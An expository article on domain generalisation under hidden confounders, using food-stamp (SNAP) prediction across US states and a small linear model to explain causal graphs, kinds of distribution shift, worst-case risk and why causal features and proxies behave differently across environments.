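# Domain generalisation under hidden confounders: why causal features and their proxies behave differently across environments

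## Environments, causal graphs and kinds of distribution shift

Domain generalisation is the machine-learning problem of training a predictor on data from several settings, such as hospitals, school districts, years or countries, so that it also works in a setting absent from the training data. Predictions often get worse in a new setting. One possible reason is an unrecorded variable that influences both the inputs and the target and differs between settings.

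Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested how well models predict who receives food stamps in a region of the United States they were not trained on. The food stamp programme, officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), is federal, but the states run it. The models used American Community Survey answers from low-income adults aged 18 to 62 with a child at home to predict whether the household had received food stamps in the past year. Gardner and colleagues held out one of the survey's ten regions, East South Central, and trained on the other nine. A carefully tuned standard model (an ensemble of decision trees) was 2.39 percentage points less accurate in the held-out region than on new cases from the training regions. The standard error is about 0.2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.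 However, the benchmark includes only tasks with a statistically significant gap, so this result doesn't show how common such gaps are.

Part of the trouble is that eligibility rules can differ by state. The Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* primer gives the standard ceiling on gross income as 130% of the federal poverty level, but states may opt for different rules. *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (2026), from the US Department of Agriculture, which oversees the programme, lists the ceiling as 130% in Alabama and 200% in Kentucky. Both states lie in the region that Gardner and colleagues held out. A household at 160% of the poverty level, with no elderly or disabled member, passes the income test in Kentucky and fails it in Alabama. If the data have no column for state policy, two such households, one in each state, can look identical.

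State policies on wages, taxes and employment can change both what a household earns and whether it receives food stamps. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) name state economic policies as a possible unmeasured influence on both. They got this candidate by asking the language model GPT-4o for possible hidden common causes. It is plausible, but they did not measure it. Suppose a model trained in some states is applied to a new one, whose economic policy is also missing from the data. Which recorded features still predict food-stamp receipt there? Does it matter whether a feature causes receipt, results from it, or only tends to accompany it?

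### Environments, and which data a method may use

$X$ denotes the recorded features and $Y$ the target. An *environment*, or domain, is a setting $e$ with its own joint distribution $P^e(X,Y)$. *Domain Generalization* (2022), a survey of causal approaches, uses the same definition. A US state is an environment, and the same state before and after a reform may count as two. Texas Public Radio (2026), in *A proposed rule to cut 6 million people off SNAP stems from this yearslong debate*, reported on a federal proposal to restrict states' freedom over income and asset limits. USDA expects the proposal to take benefits from 6.3 million people. If it took effect, a model fitted under the old rules would be applied in a new environment, even within the same state.

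In *domain generalisation*, the training data come from several environments, usually labelled by environment, and the method has no data from the environment in which it must predict. In *domain adaptation*, it also has features from the new environment, but not the targets. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) makes the same distinction. For predicting who receives food stamps in a new state, adaptation would mean having that state's survey forms with the food-stamp question left blank. Those forms show how incomes and family sizes differ from the training states. They do not show how income relates to receipt in the new state, and any conclusion about that relationship needs an assumption linking it to what the forms do show.

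### Causal graphs

A *structural causal model* consists of one equation per variable, which produces the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term. For a stripped-down version of the food-stamp case, with $U$ for economic policy, the equations are

$$\text{income} = f(U, N_1), \qquad \text{receipt} = g(\text{income}, U, N_2),$$

where the noise terms $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent of each other and of $U$. The *causal graph* has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: $U \to$ income, $U \to$ receipt, income $\to$ receipt. The direct causes of a variable are its *parents* and its direct effects are its *children*. Its *descendants* are all the variables that one can reach from it by following arrows forwards. The graph has no loops.

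The functions $f$ and $g$ are the *mechanisms*. The modeller chooses what to include in $U$ and what to leave in the mechanisms. If $U$ includes the state's income ceiling, then Alabama and Kentucky can share one function $g$ ("eligible if income is below the ceiling") and differ only in $U$. If $U$ does not include the ceiling, the two states have different mechanisms. The theory of hidden confounders in later sections assumes the first description, in which the distribution of $U$ changes and the mechanisms stay fixed.

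*Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) defines an *intervention*, written $do(x)$, as replacing the equation for one variable with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. Setting every household's income to $x$ by decree is an intervention. Looking only at households that happen to earn $x$ is *conditioning*, which may give a different result because those households may live disproportionately under one kind of policy.

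Whether one variable carries information about another depends on the paths between them, and the arrows along a path can point in either direction. In a path with more than one arrow, each pair of adjacent arrows has one of three arrangements.

- **Chain**, $A \to B \to C$. Schooling affects income, which affects receipt. Schooling therefore helps to predict receipt, but if this is the only path, it adds nothing once income is known. Conditioning on the middle variable blocks the path.
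- **Fork**, $A \leftarrow B \to C$. A common cause makes its two effects move together. Conditioning on the common cause blocks the path here too.
- **Collider**, $A \to B \leftarrow C$. Two causes share an effect. The path is blocked to begin with, and conditioning on $B$, or on a descendant of $B$, opens it.

Colliders are the least intuitive of these. Suppose a household's income is unrelated to its state's income ceiling. Both affect receipt. If a recipient household (again with no elderly or disabled member) has an income at 180% of the poverty level, its state's ceiling must be at least 180%. Income and the ceiling are therefore related among recipients, because the analyst selected on receipt, which depends on both. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) explains in much the same way that knowing a common consequence and one of its causes gives information about the other cause.

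A set of variables blocks a longer path if it blocks the path at any point. If the set blocks every path between two variables, those variables are independent given the set, in every distribution that fits the graph. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) credits this result, known as d-separation, to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It is useful because one can read independences off the graph without knowing $f$ or $g$.

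If schooling is added to the food-stamp graph as a second cause of income, income becomes a collider on the path schooling $\to$ income $\leftarrow U \to$ receipt. A model that takes income as an input conditions on it, which opens this path and links schooling to receipt through the unrecorded policy $U$. A feature can therefore gain predictive value from $U$ even if it neither directly causes receipt nor is an effect of $U$.

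### Confounders, and hidden causes of the target alone

A *confounder* of a feature and the target is a common cause of both, like $U$ above. The path income $\leftarrow U \to$ receipt stays open because $U$ is unrecorded, so we cannot condition on it. Among households that earn $x$, average receipt is the average of $g(x, U, N_2)$ over $P(U \mid \text{income}=x)$, the distribution of policies among those households. If we intervene to set income to $x$, average receipt is the average of the same function over $P(U)$, the distribution of policies in the whole population. The two averages generally differ when income carries information about policy.

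Suppose a hidden variable $W$, perhaps a state's effort to enrol eligible people, affects receipt but has no connection to income. USDA's *Reaching Those in Need* (2025) estimates that 88% of eligible people received benefits in fiscal year 2022, with wide variation between states and a rate of 98% in the department's Midwest region. Better outreach could raise that percentage without changing what anyone earns. Because $W$ is independent of income, $P(W \mid \text{income}=x) = P(W)$, and conditioning and intervening on income give the same answer within an environment. Predictions can still be wrong in a new state where $W$ has a different distribution. If the effect of $W$ adds to that of income, those predictions are off by a constant and the slope on income remains correct, whereas a confounder can make the slope wrong too.

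By this standard, it is doubtful that the eligibility rules alone are a confounder, though Gardner and colleagues call them one. A ceiling that determines who may enrol but does not affect earnings behaves like $W$. It becomes a confounder in the strict sense if people adjust their earnings to stay below it, or if states with high ceilings also have other policies that affect wages.

A policy that is uniform across a state is constant within it, so income carries no information about the policy there, and the policy confounds the relation only in data pooled from several states. Hidden conditions that vary within a state, such as the health of the local labour market, also confound the relation inside each environment. Both kinds of variable fit the definition of $U$.

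### Kinds of distribution shift

The names of the common shifts refer to the distribution that differs between two environments.

| Kind of shift | What differs | Food-stamp example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | Households in one state are poorer |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | A larger share of households in one state receives food stamps |
| Concept shift | $P(Y \mid X)$ | Households with the same recorded features have different chances of receipt |

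Food stamp (SNAP) participation gives an example of label shift across states. Tri-State Livestock News' *ERS chart shows SNAP participation state by state* reports USDA data for fiscal year 2024, in which the share of residents receiving benefits ranged from 4.8% in Utah to 21.2% in New Mexico. The difference could arise because some states have poorer households, with $P(Y \mid X)$ the same everywhere, or because some states apply a more generous rule to the same households, which would change $P(Y \mid X)$.

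These kinds of shift overlap as defined here, and Gardner and colleagues hold that nearly all real shifts are an unknown mixture of the three. Many authors define the first two more narrowly, with covariate shift meaning that $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed, and label shift meaning that $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays fixed. Even this narrower label shift generally causes concept shift, because by Bayes' rule $P(Y \mid X)$ is proportional to $P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$. Concept shift also depends on the choice of features, because $P(Y \mid X)$ may vary between states for one set of columns and stay the same for a larger or smaller set. When $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same in every environment, the relation is called invariant.

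Causal graphs connect these definitions to hidden variables. Reddy and colleagues add the environment to the graph as a node, $E$, with an arrow into $U$, so that moving to another environment directly changes only $P(U)$. Whether $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed then depends on whether $X$ blocks every path from $E$ to $Y$.

If the hidden variable affects only the features, and these cause the target ($E \to U \to X \to Y$), conditioning on $X$ blocks the only path from $E$ to $Y$. $P(Y \mid X)$ is then the same in every environment, which is covariate shift in the narrow sense. If the hidden variable affects only the target, and the features are effects of the target ($E \to U \to Y \to X$), conditioning on $Y$ blocks the path from $E$ to $X$. $P(X \mid Y)$ is then the same in every environment, which is label shift in the narrow sense. If the hidden variable affects only the target but the features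 cause the target, $P(X)$ stays fixed while $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. If the hidden variable is a confounder, it affects both $X$ and $Y$, and the graph does not guarantee that either conditional distribution stays the same.

### Measuring error: average and worst case

For a predictor $f$, the squared-error *risk* in environment $e$ is

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big].$$

With a yes-or-no target coded as 1 and 0, $f(X)$ is a predicted probability. Let $m_e(x)$ be the average of $Y$ among cases in environment $e$ with features $x$. The risk then splits into two parts:

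$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\mathrm{Var}_e(Y \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}_e\big[(m_e(X) - f(X))^2\big].$$

The first part is noise that no predictor with these features can remove in that environment. The second is the extra error from using a rule other than $m_e$, the best rule for that environment.

The *pooled predictor* ignores which case came from where. It combines all the training data and minimises the average error, a procedure known as *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). With plenty of data, and no restriction on the form of $f$, the solution is

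$$f_{\text{pool}}(x) = \sum_e P(e \mid x)\, m_e(x),$$

where $P(e \mid x)$ is the share of training cases with features $x$ that came from environment $e$. If $m_e$ is the same function in every training environment, pooling recovers it. Otherwise the pooled predictor is a compromise, and its weights change with $x$: where the features nearly give away the state, it comes close to that state's own rule.

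Average risk can hide high risk in one environment. The *worst-case risk* of $f$ is the largest $R^e(f)$ over a set of environments. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) formulates domain generalisation as finding a predictor that minimises worst-case risk over all possible environments, given samples from only a few. *Context is Environment* (2023) also aims to minimise worst-case risk, but over the unseen test environments.

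Minimising average risk and minimising worst-case risk can favour different predictors even in a trivial problem. Suppose someone must predict receipt for equal numbers of residents of Utah and New Mexico, using a single constant and no features. Average risk is lowest at the mean of the two rates, 13%, where the risk is 0.052 in Utah and 0.174 in New Mexico. Worst-case risk is lowest at New Mexico's own rate, 21.2%, which lowers the risk there only to 0.167 and raises it in Utah to 0.073. New Mexico determines the worst-case risk because its rate is closer to 50%, so its unavoidable noise is larger. A predictor with low worst-case risk can therefore still perform unequally across environments.

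Choosing the set of environments is a larger difficulty. Some methods minimise the maximum over the training environments, but a new state may be unlike all of them. The criterion is useless over every conceivable environment, because that set includes states in which receipt runs opposite to whatever $f$ predicts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that, without data from the test environment, one has to assume that some statistical regularities hold across both training and test environments. Training data can contradict such an assumption but cannot establish that it holds in an unsampled state.

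## What happens when a hidden confounder changes between environments

Training and test environments might share a fixed set of mechanisms. Under *hidden-confounder shift*, the distribution of the hidden confounder $U$ differs between environments, but the mechanisms that link $U$ to the features and the target do not, so $P(X,Y \mid U)$ is the same everywhere. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, make this assumption about hospitals whose patients come from the same subgroups in different proportions, where the data do not show each patient's subgroup. Even under this assumption, the relation between the recorded features and the target can change.

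### The observed relation as an average over U

Among cases with features $X$ in environment $e$, the distribution of the target is an average over the possible values of $U$:

$$P^e(Y \mid X) = \sum_u P(Y \mid X, u)\, P^e(u \mid X).$$

The first factor has no superscript $e$ because it follows from $P(X,Y \mid U)$, which all environments share. The second factor does depend on the environment, since by Bayes' rule

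$$P^e(u \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid u)\, P^e(u)}{\sum_{u'} P(X \mid u')\, P^e(u')}.$$

So a change in $P^e(U)$ changes the weights in the average, and the observed relation changes with them.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose $U$ is the state of the local job market, which the survey does not record.

| Local job market | Share of households with low income | Receipt if income is low | Receipt if income is higher |
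|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Strong | 20% | 40% | 10% |

In the training state, half of all households live where the market is weak. These households make up 75% of low-income households, so 62.5% of low-income households receive food stamps. In a new state, every entry in the table is the same, but only a fifth of households live where the market is weak. These households make up 43% of low-income households there, so 53% of low-income households receive food stamps.

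$P^e(Y \mid X)$ is guaranteed to stay fixed if $Y$ does not depend on $U$ once $X$ is known, or if $U$ can be inferred exactly from $X$, which leaves nothing to average over. If the new environment contains a value of $U$ that never occurred in training, the training data contain no examples from which to estimate $P(Y \mid X, u)$ for that value. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) assumes that this does not happen.

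The standard correction for covariate shift is to reweight the training cases so that their features have the same distribution as in the new environment. This doesn't help here, because 62.5% of the low-income training households are recipients however much weight the group gets. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) makes the same point about systems that learn by copying demonstrations. In its route-choice example, the hidden variable is the wind, which takes the value 1 with probability 1/4 while the demonstrations are collected. If that probability changes, the learned rule is wrong even for situations that the demonstrations cover well, and reweighting those situations doesn't change the rule.

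Correcting for label shift can be worse than doing nothing. In the training state, 33% of households receive food stamps, and 76% of recipients and 22% of non-recipients have low incomes. In the new state, 28% of households have low incomes. If the 76% and 22% still held, as label shift in the narrow sense requires, only 10.5% of households there would receive food stamps, and a low-income household would have a 28.5% chance of receiving them. In fact, 22.8% of all households and 53% of low-income households receive them. The uncorrected prediction for low-income households was 62.5%, much closer to the true 53% than the corrected 28.5%.

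### Three graphs compared

How much changes depends on which variables $U$ affects. The table assumes that no effects happen to cancel.

| Graph | $P(X)$ | $P(Y)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U \to X \to Y$ | changes | changes | fixed | changes |
| $U \to Y \to X$ | changes | changes | changes | fixed |
| $U \to X$ and $U \to Y$ | changes | changes | changes | changes |

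The first two rows are covariate shift and label shift in the narrow sense. In the first row, $P(Y \mid X, u)$ is the same for every $u$, so it comes out of the sum and the remaining weights add up to 1. When $U$ affects both $X$ and $Y$, neither factor simplifies, and all four distributions can change together.

*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl et al., 2024) gives a medical example of confounding. Demographic differences between patients may affect both a diagnosis $Y$ and a radiological image $X$. If two hospitals serve different populations, neither covariate shift correction nor label shift correction will adapt a classifier trained at one hospital to the other.

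When $X$ and $Y$ share a confounder, $X$ may cause $Y$, $Y$ may cause $X$, or there may be no arrow between them. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) discusses photographs of cows and camels, where the country influences both the animal and the landscape. A green pasture does not cause the animal to be a cow, but it is a good predictor of one in photographs from Switzerland. The paper treats the landscape as the domain and draws it as an effect of the hidden confounder, the country, whereas in hidden-confounder shift the environment determines the distribution of the confounder $U$. In both versions, the link between landscape and animal depends on where the photographs come from, and it would break if someone intervened by moving a cow to a desert.

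### The example model

A small linear model makes it possible to compute these effects exactly. It is an invented model, for illustration only:

$$\begin{aligned}
U &\sim \mathcal{N}(m, v), \\
C &= U + N_C, \\
Y &= C + U + N_Y, \\
P &= U + N_P, \\
A &= Y + N_A.
\end{aligned}$$

The four noise terms are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and are independent of each other and of $U$. The training environment has $m = 0$ and $v = 1$. Other environments may have a different mean $m$ or variance $v$, but the equations for $C$, $Y$, $P$ and $A$ stay the same.

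$C$ is a causal feature, $P$ a proxy and $A$ an anti-causal feature. For example, let $U$ be economic hardship in an area, $C$ a household's income shortfall and $Y$ the benefit it receives. Hardship raises the benefit by increasing the shortfall, and also in a second way, perhaps because more neighbours know how to apply. $P$ could be the number of vacant shops nearby, and $A$ the household's spending with its benefit card.

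Suppose a model predicts $Y$ from $C$ alone. The slope of the best line is the covariance of $C$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $C$. Since $Y = C + U + N_Y$, the covariance is $\mathrm{Var}(C) + \mathrm{Cov}(C,U) = (1+v) + v$, and so

$$\text{slope} = \frac{(1+v)+v}{1+v} = 1 + \frac{v}{1+v}.$$

The 1 is the direct effect of $C$ on $Y$. The other term is there because a household with a high $C$ probably lives in an area with a high $U$. To be exact, the average of $U$ among cases with $C = c$ is $m + \frac{v}{1+v}(c - m)$. Adding $c$ to this gives

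$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid C = c] = \left(1 + \frac{v}{1+v}\right)c + \frac{m}{1+v},$$

which for $v = 1$ is $1.5c + m/2$. A change in the mean of $U$ moves the line up or down, and a change in its variance alters the slope.

The next table splits the risk of the training rule, $1.5c$, into unavoidable noise and extra error in four environments.

| Mean and variance of $U$ | Best rule | Unavoidable error | Extra error | Total |
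|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m=0,\ v=1$ (training) | $1.5c$ | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| $m=2,\ v=1$ | $1.5c + 1$ | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| $m=0,\ v=4$ | $1.8c$ | 1.8 | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| $m=0,\ v=0$ | $c$ | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

When $U$ does not vary, outcomes are easier to predict, so the total error is lower than in training even though the rule is wrong. An unchanged or lower error in a new environment therefore does not prove that the learned relation still holds there.

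Because every coefficient in this model equals 1, $P(C \mid Y)$ happens to be the same in every environment, although $U$ is a confounder. Given $Y = y$, $C$ is normal with mean $y/2$ and variance $1/2$, whatever $m$ and $v$ are. If only $C$ and $Y$ were recorded, the data would look exactly like pure label shift in a model where $Y$ causes $C$, and a label-shift correction would work. The match with label shift disappears if $U$ has any coefficient other than 1 in the equation for $Y$, or if $P$ is among the features.

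Alabdulmohsin and colleagues rule out such coincidences by assuming *faithfulness*, which means that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. They also say that correcting for covariate or label shift leaves an error whenever there is a shift. This is generally right, but the terms for different values of $U$ can still cancel at particular values of $X$.

### When the pooled data show the opposite sign

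So far $U$ has changed the size of the slope, but it can also reverse the sign. Suppose that $C = U + N_C$ as before, but the hidden confounder now lowers the target, so that $Y = C - 3U + N_Y$. Suppose also that $U$ is constant within each environment, like a policy that is uniform across a state.

Within an environment $-3U$ is just a constant, so the slope of $Y$ on $C$ is 1. Now combine two environments of equal size, one with $U = -2$ and one with $U = 2$. In the combined data $U$ has variance 4 and $C$ has variance 5, and the slope is

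$$1 - 3 \cdot \frac{4}{4+1} = -1.4.$$

In the environment with $U = -2$, $C$ averages $-2$ and $Y$ averages $4$. In the other, $C$ averages $2$ and $Y$ averages $-4$. Each cloud of points slopes upwards, but the cloud further to the right is lower. This difference between the clouds outweighs the upward slope within each, so a line fitted to all the points slopes downwards. With these coefficients, the sign reverses when the variance of $U$ between environments exceeds $1/2$.

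This is a case of Simpson's paradox. Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, describe the paradox as an association that reverses, disappears or emerges after conditioning on a third variable. Confounding explains this case, though they argue that it cannot explain every case.

Reddy and colleagues produced the same reversal in a simulation. $Y$ depended on one feature $X$ and a hidden confounder whose mean differed widely between environments. $Y$ rose with $X$ inside each environment, but a linear regression on the pooled data had a negative slope. Their equations for a related simulation are $X = 0.3U$ and $Y = X - 2U$, plus noise, with the mean of $U$ at $-2$ in one training environment and $2$ in the other. From the first to the second, average $X$ rises by 1.2 while average $Y$ falls by 6.8.

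They found similar behaviour in three methods designed for generalisation to new environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for features on which a single predictor is optimal in every training environment, V-REx penalises differences in risk between environments, and Group DRO minimises the highest risk among them. The two-environment example above suggests why V-REx and Group DRO do not help. By symmetry, the pooled rule $-1.4c$ has a risk of 8.2 in both training environments, so there is no difference for V-REx to penalise. Group DRO cannot improve on this rule either, because no other linear rule has a lower maximum risk.

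A slope with the wrong sign can still predict better than one with the right sign. The rule $\hat{y} = c$ has the correct slope, but its risk is 37 in each of the two training environments because it does not account for $U$. The pooled slope is negative because a high $C$ indicates a high $U$, which is useful for prediction.

| Environment | Risk of $-1.4c$ | Risk of $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| $U = -2$ or $U = 2$ (training) | 8.2 | 37 |
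| $U = 0$ (new) | 6.76 | 1 |
| $U = 4$ (new) | 12.52 | 145 |

The slope of 1 is the right one for working out how raising $C$ changes $Y$, but which slope predicts $Y$ better depends on the new environment.

Reddy and colleagues recovered the rising line by giving the regression summary statistics of $X$ for each environment, such as its mean, standard deviation and quantiles. In the two-environment example, the mean alone is enough because the average of $C$ in each environment equals $U$. A regression on $C$ and this average finds $Y = C - 3 \times (\text{average } C)$, which is also correct in new environments. Computing the average for a new environment requires feature data from it, so this is domain adaptation, not domain generalisation. In their simulation, a feature that carried information about $U$ improved the predictions further, and a regression that included $U$ itself did best.

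### A changed confounder or a changed mechanism?

$P(Y \mid X)$ can differ in a new environment even when no confounder has changed. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) lists three possible causes: a changed mechanism, a change in the distribution of a hidden confounder, and selection bias, for instance when a hospital's data cover only the patients it admitted. These can look the same statistically but need different remedies.

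*Feature salience* (2026) distinguishes the first two types of change with an example. A photographer who watermarks their pictures mostly photographs dogs, so a classifier may learn to associate the watermark with dogs. The distribution of the confounder changes if the test set contains none of this photographer's pictures, whereas a mechanism changes if the photographer starts to take as many pictures of cats as of dogs. In the paper's experiments, models trained on confounded data generalised poorly after either type of change.

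The difference matters most to someone who has features from the new environment but no targets. In the example model, suppose that the average of $C$ in a new environment is 2 instead of 0, with the same variance as in training. One explanation is that the mean of $U$ has risen to 2, in which case the best rule is $1.5c + 1$. Another is that $U$ has not changed, but the equation for $C$ has become $C = U + 2 + N_C$. A given value of $C$ then indicates a lower $U$ than it did in training, and the best rule is $1.5c - 1$. The distribution of $C$ is the same in both cases, but the training rule needs corrections in opposite directions.

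Targets from the new environment would show which rule is right, but not what changed. If the mean of $U$ rises by 2, average $C$ rises by 2 and average $Y$ by 4. The same happens if $U$ stays as it was and the equations for $C$ and $Y$ each gain a constant of 2. The proxy $P$ can distinguish these cases if its equation has not changed, because its average rises by 2 only in the first.

For some changes, no set of recorded features can show whether the distribution of $U$ changed or its coefficients did. Raising the variance of $U$ from 1 to 4 while its mean is 0 has exactly the same effect on $C$, $Y$, $P$ and $A$ as keeping the variance at 1 and doubling the coefficient of $U$ in the equations for $C$, $Y$ and $P$. The only reason to prefer the first explanation is that it involves one change instead of three. *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* makes a related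 preference explicit by assuming that mechanisms rarely change between settings.

The same 2024 work describes a common test for a changed mechanism, which checks whether the distribution of a variable given its *recorded* causes differs between two settings. In the example model, this test would indicate a changed mechanism for $Y$ whenever $m$ changes, even though the equation for $Y$ stays the same.

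This also limits what one can infer from real data. Reddy and colleagues find that in eight tabular datasets, all four distributions in the comparison of graphs change between environments. They take this as a sign of hidden confounding, but changed mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

One generally cannot estimate $U$ and inspect it either, because neither a hidden confounder nor its distribution is generally identifiable from observational data (*A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding*, 2026). The paper illustrates this with coloured images of digits, for which the experimenters had chosen the confounder's distribution and therefore knew it. The distance between the learned and true distributions ranged from 0.194 to 0.566, depending on one setting of the method. Different settings selected different confounder distributions compatible with the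 same observations.

With several environments and stronger assumptions, it is possible to estimate the effect of a treatment on an outcome despite a hidden confounder. Kivva, Akbari and colleagues (2025) do this in *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments*, provided that the effect is the same in every environment and only one parameter of the system varies. They also propose a procedure to determine which parameter varied, and test their methods on synthetic data. They prove that the effect is not identifiable if the noise distributions of both the hidden confounder and the treatment vary.

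A more modest aim is to detect that a hidden confounder exists. *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (2022) does this by assuming that mechanisms change independently of each other between environments. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) also uses several environments to test the claim that there is no hidden confounding. The example model shows why this can work. If $m$ varies between environments and $v$ stays at 1, the average of $C$ is $m$ and the intercept of the best rule is $m/2$, so the two rise and fall together. Independent changes to the equations for $C$ and $Y$ would not generally produce that pattern. But such a pattern is convincing only across many environments, and the food-stamp task has only nine training regions.

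## Causal features: when their relation to the target holds and when it breaks

A causal feature is a recorded direct cause of the target, like income in the food-stamp task or $C$ in the example model. The argument for predicting from causal features alone is that the mechanism producing the target from its causes should work the same way in a new state as in an old one. This argument needs more than a stable mechanism, because in the example model the best rule for predicting $Y$ from $C$ changed even though the equation for $Y$ did not.

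### The premises

Spelled out, the argument assumes that:

- the equation that produces the target from its direct causes and noise is the same in every environment, including the new one;
- the data include all of the target's direct causes;
- environments differ only through interventions on variables other than the target;
- those interventions may be arbitrarily strong.

"Intervention" here means any replacement of a variable's equation, including a change in its noise, not only setting the variable to a constant.

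Whatever the strength of the interventions, the other premises imply that $P(Y \mid \text{causal features})$ is *invariant*, meaning it is the same in every environment. This follows from the graph, where the environment node $E$ has arrows into various variables but not into $Y$. A path from $E$ that enters $Y$ through one of $Y$'s parents is blocked because we condition on all the parents. A path that reaches $Y$ through one of $Y$'s effects must contain a collider, and conditioning on the parents alone doesn't open it.

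Hidden-confounder shift meets most of the conditions on this list, but in the example model $U$ is a direct cause of $Y$ and is not in the data.

*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) directly assumes that for some subset $S$ of the features, $P(Y \mid X_S)$ is the same in all training environments and in the new one. The target's parents are such a subset if they are all recorded and nobody has intervened on the target, but other subsets may also qualify. Training data cannot show that the relation extends to the new environment, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues doubt that one can prove anything useful about domain generalisation without such an assumption.

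### Why no other predictor has a lower worst case

Let $f_S$ be the predictor that returns the average of $Y$ given the features in such a subset $S$. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that no predictor, even one that uses every feature, has a lower worst-case risk than $f_S$ over all environments that share the same $P(Y \mid X_S)$.

In outline, the proof compares $f_S$ with any rival $g$. For any environment in the set, we can build a second one with the same joint distribution of $Y$ and $X_S$, but with all the other features replaced by random noise independent of them. $P(Y \mid X_S)$ hasn't changed, so the second environment is also in the set. The other features are useless there, so $g$ cannot have lower risk than $f_S$, whose risk is the same in both environments. So for every environment in the set, there is one where the risk of $g$ is at least as high as the risk of $f_S$ in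 the original.

The proof requires an environment in which the other features have lost all connection to the target. If the interventions are too weak to produce one, a predictor that uses those features may have a lower worst-case error. Methods such as anchor regression exploit this by assuming shifts of limited size.

Average error can matter as well as worst-case error, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues have a result about it for a narrower model. The target depends linearly on the features in $S$, and one additional feature equals $\gamma Y$ plus noise, with $\gamma$ drawn at random for each environment. If $\gamma$ has mean zero, using $S$ alone gives an average error on new environments no higher than that of pooled regression on all features. If the mean is not zero, this is guaranteed only when $\gamma$ varies enough. That condition seems right, because a feature that equals roughly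 $Y$ plus noise in every environment is worth using.

### What a hidden parent changes

*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) studies the case in which some of the target's parents are missing from the data. The relation between $Y$ and the recorded parents is then an average over the hidden parents, as in the formula for $P^e(Y \mid X)$ in the previous section. The weights in this average can differ between environments.

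This happens whether or not the hidden parent is a confounder. In their linear example, the hidden parent is independent of the recorded parent, so it isn't a confounder. When its mean rises, the fitted rule is still off by a constant, as with the outreach variable $W$ in the first section.

With a hidden confounder, invariance can fail even when the intervention is on the recorded feature. In the example model, adding 2 to everyone's $C$ without changing $U$ changed the best rule from $1.5c$ to $1.5c - 1$, so $P(Y \mid C)$ is not invariant under interventions on $C$. Raising $C$ by one unit still raises $Y$ by one unit. The *causal predictor* $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(C=c)]$, which equals $c$ in the training environment, relies only on this effect.

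Surprisingly, the causal predictor can still have the lowest worst-case risk. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, write the target as $Y = f(X) + \xi$, where $f$ is the causal function and $\xi$ combines the noise with the effect of the hidden variables and has mean zero. For a rival $g$ and an environment $i$ produced by an intervention on $X$, the risk is

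$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[(Y-g(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_i\big[(f(X)-g(X))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}[\xi^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[\xi\,(f(X)-g(X))\big].$$

If $g$ is the causal function itself, only $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$ remains. Interventions on $X$ don't affect $\xi$, so the causal function has this same risk in every environment. Another function can have lower risk in the training environment, because $\xi$ and $X$ are correlated there and the last term can be negative. But if an intervention removes the dependence between $X$ and the hidden variables, for instance by assigning $X$ at random, the last term is zero and the other function's risk is at least $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$. The causal function is therefore worst-case optimal if the set of possible interventions includes at least one of this kind.

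For linear predictors, Christiansen and colleagues show that it is also enough for interventions to be able to shift the features arbitrarily far in every direction, because any predictor whose slope differs from the causal one then has unbounded error.

We can therefore drop the premise that all parents are recorded, but we must instead assume that the distribution of $\xi$ stays fixed. For this reason, Christiansen and colleagues exclude interventions on the hidden variables and on the target. This rules out hidden-confounder shift, which is an intervention on a hidden variable.

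### The example model with C alone

Comparing the causal predictor $c$ with the pooled predictor $1.5c$ in the example model shows how much this exclusion matters. The comparison starts from the training environment, where $U$ has mean 0 and variance 1.

The error of the causal predictor is $Y - C = U + N_Y$, which has variance 2. The error of the pooled predictor is $Y - 1.5C = 0.5U - 0.5N_C + N_Y$, which has variance 1.5. If the mean of $U$ rises by $m$, the mean errors become $m$ and $m/2$, which add $m^2$ and $m^2/4$ to the respective risks.

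| Environment | Risk of $c$ (causal) | Risk of $1.5c$ (pooled) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of $U$ rises by $m$ | $2 + m^2$ | $1.5 + m^2/4$ |
| $C$ rises by $s$ for everyone, $U$ unchanged | 2 | $1.5 + s^2/4$ |
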